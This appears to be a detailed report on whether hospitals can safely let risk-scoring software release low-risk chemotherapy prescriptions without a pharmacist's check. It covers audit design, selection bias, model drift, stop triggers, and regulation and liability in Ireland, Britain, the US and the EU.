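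The best support comes from the radiotherapy checklist. Of the physicists who used it, 75% noticed that a plan's dose was too high or too low, compared with 25% of those who didn't. All of the physicists who used it noticed the poor coverage of the target, compared with half of those who didn't. Only 17% of the residents who used it noticed the poor coverage, which suggests that a prompt to look at something doesn't help much if the person can't recognise the problem.

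The benefit may also fade as staff get used to the list and start ticking boxes without thinking. Entering a value requires more attention than ticking a box, provided the software doesn't fill it in automatically, but it also takes longer. In the Japanese hospitals, the 19-item list added about two minutes to each check, which would come to about 860 hours a year over 25,000 low-risk prescriptions. Requiring entries only for the two or three items most likely to be wrong for each drug would take less time.

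### Inserting test errors

Another remedy is to put invented prescriptions with known errors into the queue. This makes errors more common, gives pharmacists feedback when they miss one, and lets the hospital measure how well the check works.

Adding about 400 test prescriptions containing deliberate errors to the imaginary year's low-risk group, or about one for every 60 real prescriptions, would make errors as common there as in the high-risk group. Checking them would take pharmacists about 29 hours a year at the usual time per check. If pharmacists caught 70% of the test errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 65% to 74%. This would be far more precise than an estimate based on the 50 real errors, which the hospital may never discover.

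The clearest example comes from cancer radiotherapy rather than drug treatment. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) secretly added 20 faulty treatment plans to a hospital's weekly chart rounds over nine weeks, and the doctors caught 55% of them.

Later papers often give a higher figure. Li and colleagues report that the doctors detected 67% of the anomalous prescriptions, and Thropp, Hepel and colleagues (2025) give the same figure in *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*. The 67% and 55% figures are compatible if the first covers only the plans in which the prescription itself was wrong and the second covers all 20. The 67% is very imprecise because only some of the 20 plans can be prescription errors.

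Chera and colleagues report that doctors caught 75% of the faulty plans shown in the first half hour of the meetings and 25% of those shown in the second. Detection also rose from 33% in the first five weeks of the study to 73% in the last four, as more of the doctors became aware of the study. The percentages imply that the doctors caught 9 of 12 faulty plans in the first half hour and 2 of 8 in the second, and 3 of 9 in the first five weeks and 8 of 11 in the last four.

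The rise from 33% to 73% is consistent with people checking more carefully when they know that some plans contain test errors, but with so few plans it could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the improvement would last for years, or whether staff would learn to recognise the tests and check only those carefully.

Errors planted as tests can also give a false picture of how well people find real ones. A tenfold overdose is easy to invent and easy to catch, but it is much harder to simulate a side effect that the patient mentioned in clinic and nobody recorded. The hospital should base its tests on errors that its software has missed, such as a carboplatin dose calculated from an old creatinine result, and report the detection rate for each type of error.

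The obvious danger is that a pharmacist approves a test prescription and the pharmacy makes it up for a real patient. Talcott and colleagues put most of their errors in palliative cases to avoid any risk of treating a living patient with a faulty plan. This may have lowered the detection rate, because some doctors may think that palliative cases need less review. A pharmacy should be able to avoid both problems with these safeguards:

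- Every test prescription belongs to an invented patient with a complete invented record, so that nobody changes a real patient's notes.
- The systems for preparing, labelling and dispensing drugs refuse these patients' identity numbers, even if a pharmacist approves the prescription.
- The software cancels the test and tells the pharmacist as soon as they approve or query it, before anyone phones a doctor.
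- A named person outside the checking team keeps the list of tests and confirms each day that every one has been cancelled.
- The hospital inserts no tests during a system failure, when staff may work from paper copies that lack these blocks.

Before the first test, the hospital should try to send an invented prescription through to preparation to confirm that the block works. It should suspend the tests if an invented prescription ever gets past the pharmacist's screen.

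Staff should know that test errors are used, but not when to expect them. If managers use the results to discipline individual pharmacists, pharmacists will probably question every minor irregularity to protect themselves, and doctors will spend time answering questions about correct prescriptions. The results are more useful for deciding whether the low-risk check works well enough to keep, and whether some of the time spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

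## Auditing prescriptions that no pharmacist checked

A hospital that releases low-risk prescriptions without a pharmacist's check also stops learning about most of the errors in them. In the imaginary year described earlier, pharmacists find about 383 serious errors, all in the high-risk group. The low-risk group contains another 50, but nobody is looking for them. If the hospital calculates the software's sensitivity from its intervention records, it will get 383 out of 383, or 100%.

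Now suppose the software gets worse and puts 50 more of the serious errors in the low-risk group. Pharmacists find 340 errors instead of 383, and the number of serious errors that nobody stops rises from about 118 to 160. The measured sensitivity is still 100%, and managers might even take the drop in errors found as a sign of better prescribing.

To notice the change, the hospital has to keep checking a random sample of the prescriptions it would otherwise release unchecked. Most of the research behind this advice concerns bail decisions, heart disease, laboratory tests and screening, but the statistical problem is the same for cancer prescriptions.

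### Why the remaining records mislead

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. Similarly, a hospital usually learns that a prescription had a problem only if somebody checks it. Lakkaraju and colleagues address this by making use of the fact that some judges release defendants whom others would hold. A fixed cut-off provides no such variation, because the software handles every low-scoring prescription the same way.

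Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
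|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other nine-tenths have cancer at the same rate, the scan picked up 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the results are biased if doctors also used other information about the patient. Pharmacies would have this problem if they checked a released prescription only when a nurse was worried about it.

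A model trained only on cases that were checked because someone suspected a problem can perform worse than chance on unchecked cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whose coronary arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. Among such patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting who would need a blocked artery treated. Among patients who had no such test, the AUCs for predicting serious heart events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The two outcomes differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

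Their explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal electrocardiogram for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with hidden disease, and the model learns a link that doesn't hold for untested patients. Similarly, if pharmacists see released paclitaxel prescriptions only when a patient has complained of tingling fingers, a model trained on those cases could learn that an ordinary-looking prescription is a bad sign.

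Selection can also make software look worse than it is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, built models that predict the results of three common laboratory tests, then simulated using them to discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. With those tests missing from the records, the AUC was calculated from only the harder cases and came out up to 20% too low, although the models had not changed. A hospital that audits no unchecked prescriptions could wrongly calculate both a sensitivity of 100% and a falling AUC in the same month.

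If a hospital judged high-risk prescriptions by a pharmacist's check, but released ones by whether anyone reported harm, its risk score would look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity and specificity both look too high when researchers use a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones.

### How retraining can deepen a blind spot

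Suppose a cancer service writes 3,000 carboplatin prescriptions a year and 2% of them contain a serious error. Pharmacists catch 85% of these errors in the prescriptions they check. The supplier retrains the model every year and counts every prescription without a recorded intervention as safe, even if nobody checked it.

| Year | Released unchecked | Checked | Errors found | Error rate in the training data | True error rate |
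|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 51 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 34 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 17 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2% |

As the apparent error rate falls, the retrained model gives carboplatin prescriptions lower scores, so the software releases more of them without a pharmacist's check. This is a self-fulfilling feedback loop, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as one where a model leads to decisions that confirm its predictions. The speed of the decline in this example is invented, and a real model would also use other inputs.

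*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analysed the best-known example of a feedback loop. Software sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime, the police record more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send them back. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such a loop in health care, but warned that biased predictions could enter later training data in the same way. Better overall results after retraining don't rule this out. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which studied image and language models, found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases.

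The supplier could instead leave the unchecked prescriptions out of the training data. That avoids the false "safe" labels, but the model then has no low-scoring examples to learn from. A common correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but this doesn't work if the sample contains none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling in missing labels where experts make consistent decisions. For a pharmacy, this would mean assuming that a prescription is safe if pharmacists nearly always approved others like it. That may often be right, but the model would also learn to miss the errors that pharmacists consistently miss.

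### A random audit, step by step

Corbin and colleagues simulated a remedy that suits a pharmacy well. The software withheld a random 5% of its alerts, so doctors still ordered some of the predictable tests. Counting each of those results 20 times, to stand for the missing ones, recovered the models' true performance. The researchers preferred a random draw to estimating how often doctors ignore alerts, because doctors may ignore them for reasons that aren't in the record.

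For cancer prescriptions, the audit could work like this:

1. **Draw the sample.** Whenever a prescription qualifies for release, the software makes a random draw. With a 6% chance of selection, about 1,500 of the 25,000 low-risk prescriptions go to a pharmacist each year. Nobody can swap a prescription for an easier one or skip the draw on a busy day.
2. **Hide it in the ordinary queue.** The selected prescription joins the high-risk ones, unmarked, before the pharmacy prepares the drug. The pharmacist can still stop an error, and can't tell which prescriptions belong to the audit as long as the queue isn't sorted by score. About one in 18 would be an audit case.
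3. **Review some of them again.** Another pharmacist rechecks a random part of the sample without seeing the first result, and talks to the nurse or the patient.
4. **Grade the findings by harm.** A panel rates each problem without knowing the prescription's score.
5. **Weight the findings.** Each problem counts as 1 divided by the chance that its prescription had of entering the sample.

The second reviewer should go through the full list of checks, even for a late cycle of treatment. Zecchini and colleagues report that pharmacists in Grenoble compared new prescriptions with the specialists' decision and the diagnosis, but had a separate list of checks for renewals. An audit that used only the renewal list could miss a wrong regimen at every cycle.

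Reviewers cannot grade a problem if the pharmacist records too little about it. In *The impact of a Post-Take Ward Round Pharmacist on the Risk Score*, a study of general hospital patients, a panel could not rate 57 of 225 recommendations (25%) by ward pharmacists in one group because the notes lacked the necessary information. The auditor should record the prescribed dose, the correct dose and the results that support the correct dose. The hospital should treat an ungraded problem as serious until someone supplies the missing details.

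The weights matter when some prescriptions are more likely to enter the sample than others. If prescription i has a chance πᵢ of selection, the estimate is

serious errors in the low-risk group ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ

with one term for each serious error that the audit finds. Suppose the hospital samples 5% of 24,000 prescriptions for common regimens and 50% of 1,000 for rare ones, and finds two serious errors among the common regimens and four among the rare ones. The estimate is 2/0.05 + 4/0.5 = 48 errors. Without the weights, six errors in 1,700 checks would suggest 88.

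The hospital can then estimate the software's sensitivity as 383/(383 + 48), or 89%, if pharmacists catch the same share of errors in both groups. But one error fewer among the common regimens would raise this estimate to 93%, and one more would lower it to 85%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in their example, where the corrected sensitivity is 100% if biopsies of people with normal scans find no cancers, 87% if they find one and 77% if they find two. For a single year, it is safer to report the number of errors found and the range of rates consistent with it.

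### How many checks are enough

If a share r of released prescriptions contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%. For small r, it is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the hospital needs about 3/0.002 = 1,500 checks that find no serious error. At the Japanese hospitals' average time per check, these would take about 106 hours, or 6% of the time saved by releasing the low-risk group.

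The figure of 1,500 clean checks assumes that auditors catch every serious error. If they catch 85%, the hospital needs 1,500/0.85, or about 1,765 clean checks. They may well catch fewer. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists working alone missed 45% of inappropriate outpatient prescriptions. At that rate, the audit would need about 2,730 clean checks. These were not cancer prescriptions, and "inappropriate" covers many minor faults, so the 45% may overstate how often auditors would miss serious errors in SACT.

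Pharmacists in that study missed only 2% when a language model helped them. A hospital could give its auditors a similar tool, provided the tool uses different data and methods from the scoring software. But the pharmacists also accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms, so someone should confirm each finding before it counts.

The low-risk group in the imaginary year would probably fail this audit, as it should. Its true error rate is 0.2%, so an auditor who caught every error would expect to find three in 1,500 prescriptions, and would have only a 5% chance of finding none. Finding exactly three would be consistent with any true rate from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or 10 to 146 errors in the whole group.

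Software that meets the limit can still fail the audit. If its true error rate were 0.1%, half the limit, an auditor who missed nothing would have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. The hospital can allow for this with a larger sample. Showing a rate below 0.2% takes about 2,370 checks if one error is found and about 3,150 if two are. The hospital has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance, because software will nearly always pass an audit that continues until the result looks good.

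A limit of 0.2% is also a much weaker standard than matching the pharmacists. If they checked the low-risk group in the imaginary year, they would miss serious errors in 7.5 prescriptions, or 0.03% of the group. Showing that the error rate in released prescriptions is no higher than this would take 10,000 checks that found no serious errors, by auditors who never miss one, and would use up 40% of the time saved.

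### Rare regimens and small groups of patients

A 6% sample would include only six of 100 released prescriptions for a rare regimen. If none of the six had an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 39%. If the hospital checked 50 of the 100 and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the 100 contained at most four. The hospital may as well keep checking every prescription for such a regimen, since 100 checks take only seven hours a year. Several hospitals that use the same protocol and software could also pool their audits, although good results at four could hide a broken laboratory link at the fifth.

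Groups of patients need the same attention. Suppose 2,500 of the released prescriptions are for patients who need an interpreter, and nurses record fewer of their side effects because the conversation is harder. The unrecorded side effects lower these patients' risk scores. If 1% of their prescriptions contain a serious error, that is 25 errors, half of the total for all low-risk prescriptions, even though the overall error rate is still 0.2%.

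A 6% audit covers 150 of these patients' prescriptions. Auditors who catch 85% of errors would have a 28% chance of finding none, and finding none would show only that the error rate was below about 2%. Sampling 30% of the group would give 750 checks and reduce that chance to about 0.2%. The hospital could also use the higher rate for patients who have blood tests elsewhere, or for very frail patients, whose creatinine can be misleading.

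The records from before release don't reliably show which groups have more errors. Schubert and colleagues cite research showing that differences in testing can bias the labels for some groups of patients. Pharmacists may likewise have asked fewer questions about patients with little in their notes.

### What to log

An audit finding is most useful if the hospital can work out why the software released the prescription and which other patients the same problem affects. The hospital needs a record of each prescription as it stood when the software scored it to do this.

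| What to record | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each input, with the time of the sample and the time the result arrived | Tell a wrong score from a right score on old data |
| Version of the model, the rules and the treatment protocol | Find every patient whose prescription used a faulty version |
| Score, cut-off and result of each rule | Try a different cut-off on past prescriptions |
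| Chance of selection for the audit, and whether it was selected | Weight the findings |
| Overrides, with the person's reason | Learn what staff noticed that the software missed |
| Changes, delays and cancellations after release | Find errors that a nurse or doctor caught late |
| Side effects, admissions and deaths | Look for harm |

Cancer services already have a standard scale for side effects, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* explains that the scale assigns grades to symptoms and abnormal blood results. The hospital can use these grades to compare one month or one regimen with another.

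The log should also show which results are missing. Johns and colleagues gave missing laboratory values their own category instead of filling them in with an average. About 24% of the prescription lines in Strasbourg had no creatinine result, so a missing value there was not unusual. A jump from 24% to 40% in one week would be unusual, but a hospital can only notice it if it knows its normal rate.

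### Signals between audits

A 6% audit of 25,000 prescriptions produces only 125 checks a month, so the hospital should watch other figures that change sooner.

The quickest way to audit the software is to track the share of prescriptions it releases. Suppose a cancer service writes about 960 prescriptions a week and the software releases half of them. Chance alone would keep the weekly number between roughly 450 and 510, so a week with 580 releases needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, such as a clinic moving its patients to a different day. The hospital should look at the scores for each regimen separately, since a change in the mix of patients can shift the total even if the software works as well as before.

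Late interventions are more informative but harder to interpret. Ranchon and colleagues report that doctors in Lyon had to give a signed "green light" confirming that the patient was well enough for the drug. If a doctor withholds the green light after the software has released the prescription, someone should find out whether the reason was already in the record. But a fall in late interventions can mean either that there are fewer errors or that nurses have stopped looking for them.

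Counting admissions for side effects is a poor way to detect prescription errors because cancer drugs cause so many admissions even at the right dose. If 5% of the 25,000 released cycles led to an admission, there would be 1,250 a year, and chance alone could move that number up or down by about 70. If half of the 50 serious errors each caused an extra admission, the additional 25 would be too few to distinguish from chance. An underdose would not add any admissions for side effects. Reviewing the records of the most severe cases is more likely to reveal an error.

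### Drift

A model can become less accurate when drugs, protocols, patients or recording habits change. This is called drift. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) warns that drift can make medical models trained on past data obsolete, and also covers the problems of moving a model to a different clinical setting.

When a new drug is introduced, the model has no past prescriptions for it to learn from. Depending on how the developers coded drug names, the model may treat the new one as missing or as average, and give its prescriptions a low risk score. The new drug can also affect scores for older treatments, because if fitter patients switch to it, those who stay on the old drug will be frailer than the patients in the training data.

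Doctors can give pembrolizumab as 200 mg every three weeks or 400 mg every six weeks. If a hospital changes its protocol from the first schedule to the second, the model may at first flag every 400 mg dose as unusual. After retraining, both doses and both intervals look normal, so the model might pass 400 mg after only three weeks, twice the intended amount. A rule that checks the dose and interval together would catch this if someone had updated it.

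If a laboratory changes its creatinine test and the new method gives results 10% too low, the estimated filtration rate comes out 11% too high. A patient with a rate of 75 mL/min appears to have 83, and at an AUC of 5 the carboplatin dose rises from 500 mg to about 540 mg. Each result still looks plausible, and the share of prescriptions released may hardly change. The audit wouldn't find the error either, because the pharmacist relies on the same creatinine result. The laboratory has to tell the pharmacy about the new method and compare the two methods on the same blood samples.

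Audits are also slow to detect sudden faults. If a protocol error affected ten released prescriptions, there would be a 54% chance that a 6% sample included none of them. This is one reason to suspend release whenever a protocol or laboratory method changes, as in the earlier safety case. The hospital should resume release only after pharmacists have checked a set number of prescriptions under the new conditions.

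### When to tighten, stop or start again

The stop rule in the safety case covers the limited release. Once release is routine, the hospital also needs triggers for smaller responses, such as lowering the cut-off, and a named person who can stop releases the same day. For the imaginary cancer service, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| One potentially fatal error in a prescription that the software released or would have released | Stop releasing that regimen and recheck its recent prescriptions |
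| Six serious errors in twelve months of a 6% audit | Lower the cut-off and double the sample |
| A clearly higher error rate in one group of patients | Return that group to full checking |
| A broken laboratory link, or an unexplained jump in the share released | Return everyone to full checking until someone finds the cause |
| A retrained model, a new input or a second change of cut-off within a year | Approve the model again, with new shadow running |

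At the expected serious error rate of 0.2%, auditors who catch 85% of these errors would find two or three a year, and would reach the second trigger of six by chance in about one year in 22. If the true rate doubled, they would have a 40% chance of reaching six within a year, and if it tripled, 77%. A lower trigger would detect a doubling more often but cause more false alarms. Checking the running total every month would also cause more false alarms, because the total would have more opportunities to reach six by chance.

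Lowering the cut-off helps only if the errors have scores just below it. A carboplatin dose based on an old creatinine result may have one of the lowest scores, and the cut-off would have to fall almost to zero before a pharmacist saw it. For errors like this, the hospital should add a rule or stop releasing the regimen without a pharmacist's check. The audit log contains the score of every error found, so the hospital can use it to choose the right remedy. After the cut-off changes, earlier audit results still count for prescriptions that would also have been released unchecked under the new one.

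Re-approval should include testing the new model on the audit sample, with its sampling weights, because these are the only low-scoring prescriptions that pharmacists have checked without a particular reason. The developers must not train the new model on these prescriptions. Each year's sample contains only a few serious errors, so the team may also need test prescriptions with deliberate errors to see whether the new model is better.

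### Could the hospital go back?

*Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) describes an American hospital that returned to fuller pharmacist checking, though not for cancer drugs. Most emergency department orders at Providence Portland Medical Center used to bypass the pharmacist. Since August 2024, pharmacists have had to review nearly all of them, except those for a small group of low-risk drugs that patients need urgently.

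Researchers there are comparing reported safety events for ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, in the year before the change and the year after. The study was still running in April 2026. Its result will be hard to interpret. Pharmacists now see every ceftriaxone order and may report errors that nobody noticed before, so reports could rise even if patients are safer. The team chose ceftriaxone because it had the most reports, so reports could also fall by chance. A random audit before the change would have given a fairer baseline.

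As in the earlier example of an outage, a return to full checking depends on having enough staff. The imaginary service releases about 100 prescriptions each working day, and a pharmacist already audits six of them. Checking the other 94 would take about 6.6 hours, nearly a full working day for one pharmacist.

The hospital can find out whether it has that time by turning off automatic release on one randomly chosen day every three months and recording how many patients wait longer for treatment. Over a year, the four days would add about 376 prescriptions to the audit and give staff some practice with routine cycles. If the pharmacy can't keep up, the hospital should release fewer prescriptions without a check. For example, with three spare hours a day, pharmacists could check about 42 more prescriptions, so the hospital should release no more than roughly that number unchecked each day.

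## Who is responsible, and what the rules allow

A hospital that uses a score only to reorder its pharmacists' queue can easily follow the verification rules, because a pharmacist still checks every prescription. Automatic release is much harder to reconcile with them, because under the written rules in Ireland, England and the United States, a pharmacist is expected to review cancer prescriptions. Scotland now allows fewer checks for some treatments, but it bases this on the regimen, not on a software score.

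### Do the rules permit automatic release?

Under Recommendation 59 of Ireland's 2014 review of oncology medication safety, a chemotherapy prescription "should be checked by a pharmacist, who has demonstrated their appropriate competence". The pharmacist also needs local authorisation for the task. A recommendation is weaker than a statute, but the national prescribing system enforces this one, so that system would have to change before a hospital could release prescriptions automatically.

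It would also need to replace other work that Irish pharmacists do at the same step, such as choosing the product and rounding the dose. In a training example from the National Cancer Control Programme, a doctor orders 72.95 mg of cisplatin in a litre of fluid, and the pharmacist changes it to 70 mg in half a litre. That lowers the dose by about 4%, within the programme's preferred limit of under 5%.

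In England, a regional policy, NHS England's *Systemic Anti-Cancer Treatment Management Policy Adult Patients* (2018), states that "All SACT prescriptions must be clinically verified by a Pharmacist". The pharmacist then signs the prescription or authorises it electronically. An older contract specification, NHS England's *2013/14 NHS Standard Contract for Cancer* (2013), requires "sufficient oncology pharmacists and technical pharmacy staff for the checking of prescriptions". That clause is about staffing, but it would be hard for a hospital to use it to justify operating without anyone checking prescriptions.

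Under Scotland's guidance, pharmacists should "routinely" verify prescriptions at every cycle. Exceptions are allowed only from cycle 2, and only for regimens that have passed the national risk assessment. The treatment protocol must set out the reduced checks, and each health board can decide whether to adopt them. A hospital can't exempt prescriptions based only on its own software, however good the software's results are.

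Other steps in the Scottish process also depend on verification. Pharmacy staff in cancer services must confirm that a prescription has been verified before they release the drug, and the two people at the bedside check for a signature showing this. If software released a prescription outside an approved scheme, the nurse would find no signature and should stop.

Under this approach, some cycles of a regimen can go without a pharmacist's check even if the hospital has no scoring software. Software that flagged old blood results at those cycles would add a safeguard instead of removing one. This is probably the easiest way to introduce such software under current British rules.

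*Learning from Gosport*, a letter in The Pharmaceutical Journal about British hospital standards, says that the Joint Commission, a major accreditor of American hospitals, requires a pharmacist to carry out the complete review of whether a medicine is appropriate. In other countries, the Commission's international standards let other trained staff do a partial review when no pharmacist is available, as long as a pharmacist does a full one within 24 hours. That exception wouldn't help with SACT infusions, since the patient may have had the whole dose before the full review.

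American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also have a pharmacist supervise compounding, packaging and dispensing. "Supervise" is looser than "review", so a hospital might argue that a pharmacist who oversees the software meets this federal requirement. The hospital would still have to satisfy its accreditor and its state's own pharmacy rules.

In practice, American hospitals have made wide exceptions, as Providence Portland did for its emergency department until 2024. The exceptions that remain there cover urgent, low-risk drugs, and a planned chemotherapy infusion doesn't fit that description.

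| Place | Who must check | Room for automatic release |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | An authorised pharmacist | None in the national system |
| England, regional policy | A pharmacist, for all SACT | None in the wording |
| Scotland, cycle 1 | A trained pharmacist or technician | None |
| Scotland, later cycles | The same, routinely at every cycle | Only for regimens with national and local approval |
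| US, accredited hospitals | A pharmacist | Exceptions exist, but not for routine SACT |

Staff who verify SACT prescriptions must also show that they are competent. RM Partners' *Medicines optimisation*, a page from a London cancer network, describes the digital passport that the British Oncology Pharmacy Association (BOPA) provides for this. The passport has separate parts for solid tumours and blood cancers, for adults and children, and for transplants and CAR-T cell therapy. Hospitals could also approve software separately for each area, so that good results in adult breast cancer would not qualify it for use in childhood leukaemia.

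### When the software becomes a medical device

Permission to skip a check doesn't settle whether a company may sell software that replaces it. In the US, decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and devices, interprets them. The software must:

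1. not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing
2. work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, a term that includes pharmacists
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

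The guidance is not binding. None of its examples covers a pharmacist's queue or automatic release, so applying it to either takes some interpretation.

Software that only reorders the queue could meet all four conditions. Ordinary blood results should meet the first condition. The agency treats heart enzyme readings repeated over 24 hours as a pattern, but its exempt examples include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry. One creatinine result per cycle is well short of a pattern. A model like the one from Reims could fail the second condition because it uses the time of admission and whether a junior doctor wrote the prescription. The agency accepts information when well-understood sources support its relevance to patient care, and a manufacturer might struggle to show such support for using the doctor's seniority.

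For the third condition, the exempt examples include drug interaction alerts and a warning about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin. A risk score is a single output, though, and the agency prefers software that offers a list of options. It relaxed this preference in January 2026. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency will not enforce device rules on software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

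The fourth condition is the hardest for a trained model to meet. One of the agency's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it uses, how the training and test data differ, or which variables influenced the result. A queue that showed only "risk 0.07" would probably fail the condition for the same reasons. It might meet the condition if it showed the age of each blood result, listed missing information, and came with a plain explanation of how the developers built and tested it.

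Automatic release almost certainly fails the third and fourth conditions, because no professional reviews the recommendation before the software acts on it. The same rule can therefore be exempt in one product and regulated in another. A creatinine check is probably exempt if it warns a pharmacist that a result is old, but probably not if it sends the prescription to preparation when the result is recent. A product that does both could have one exempt function and one regulated one.

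The agency bases the fourth condition partly on automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt. If a hospital's pharmacists skim the bottom of the queue, its software may therefore be formally exempt but work much like automatic release.

European law covers this kind of software more readily. In a 2017 ruling on Philips software for intensive care, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function that uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the patient's body. The case concerned an older directive, but the Medical Device Regulation that replaced it has a similar definition. Under that regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It is class III, the strictest, if the decisions could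 cause death or irreversible harm. The maker of a tool that only orders the pharmacists' queue could argue for a lower class because a pharmacist still checks each prescription, but the maker of a tool that releases chemotherapy without that check could not.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk and requires their makers to design them for human oversight. These duties don't apply yet. Makers could meet them more easily for a queue than for automatic release, where people would have to oversee the system as a whole instead of each prescription.

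How the rules apply depends largely on what the maker says the software is for, including in Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. If a company sells software to sort the pharmacist's queue and a hospital uses it to release prescriptions, the company's safety evidence no longer covers that use. In the EU, whoever changes a device's purpose in this way can take on the maker's legal duties.

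### When a released prescription harms a patient

Suppose software releases a fourth cycle of pembrolizumab even though a liver test from the day before was badly abnormal, and the treatment makes the liver damage worse. Under settled principles of English law, the prescriber owes the patient a duty of care even if software checks the prescription afterwards. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and must also run a safe system. To win compensation, the patient must show that someone fell below the proper standard and that this probably caused the harm.

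How a court would apply these principles to automatic release is less certain. The court would ask whether a responsible body of professionals supports the practice and whether the practice is logical. A written policy that a pharmacist must verify every SACT prescription would count heavily against the hospital, though it would not decide the case. The safety case could help either side, because it would show that the hospital took care but also that it knew old blood results were a hazard.

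To prove that the missing check caused harm, a patient would need to show that a pharmacist would have found the problem. If the abnormal liver result was in the record, the patient could argue that a pharmacist would probably have seen it. But a pharmacist would probably also have missed breathlessness that the patient had mentioned and nobody had written down. Patients would therefore find it hardest to blame the missing check for the errors that software is most likely to miss because of gaps in the record.

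A patient who received too little treatment may have an even harder case. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis. A patient underdosed because of the software could face the same obstacle if the full dose had less than a 50% chance of working.

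Responsibility would vary with what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who is most exposed | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The prescriber overlooked a result that was in the record | The prescriber, and the hospital as employer | How far the prescriber could rely on the software |
| The laboratory link broke and the software reread old data | The maker, if the software should have stopped; the hospital, if it ignored a warning | How to divide the blame |
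| The hospital released a regimen that the maker had excluded | The hospital | Whether the managers who approved it face professional action |
| A pharmacist passed the prescription in an audit before treatment | The pharmacist, and the hospital as employer | Little, since a person made the check |

A pharmacist who never saw a prescription cannot have checked it negligently. Attention would turn to those who approved the system, probably including the chief pharmacist. The General Pharmaceutical Council regulates pharmacy in Great Britain, and its *Standards for Chief Pharmacists* set out what a chief pharmacist must do to help the organisation provide safe services. The Council wrote them after legal orders removed the threat of criminal sanctions for inadvertent preparation and dispensing errors in hospitals.

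That protection might cover a technician who unknowingly prepares a wrong dose that the software released. It probably wouldn't cover the decision to drop the pharmacist's check, because that decision is deliberate. The orders also don't prevent civil claims or professional discipline. After the Adelaide underdosing, regulators pursued cases against pharmacists as well as doctors.

The software's maker could be liable for negligence or for supplying a defective product. British law is unclear on whether software on its own counts as a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) includes software, but applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A contract between the maker and the hospital can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away the patient's rights.

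### Who decides what

The people who are responsible for automatic release should have the power to refuse or stop it. Scotland's existing oversight of cancer treatment could be extended to scoring software. The Scottish Government makes each health board's chief executive responsible for following the guidance. It also requires a named lead clinician for systemic anti-cancer therapy, a consultant who is supported by pharmacy and nursing leads and reports on safety every year. Boards must also review every death within 30 days of treatment, and those reviews could record whether software had released the last prescription.

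For the hospital in the earlier safety case, a workable division might be:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a regimen and its cut-off | Medical director | Needs the agreement of the chief pharmacist and the SACT lead clinician |
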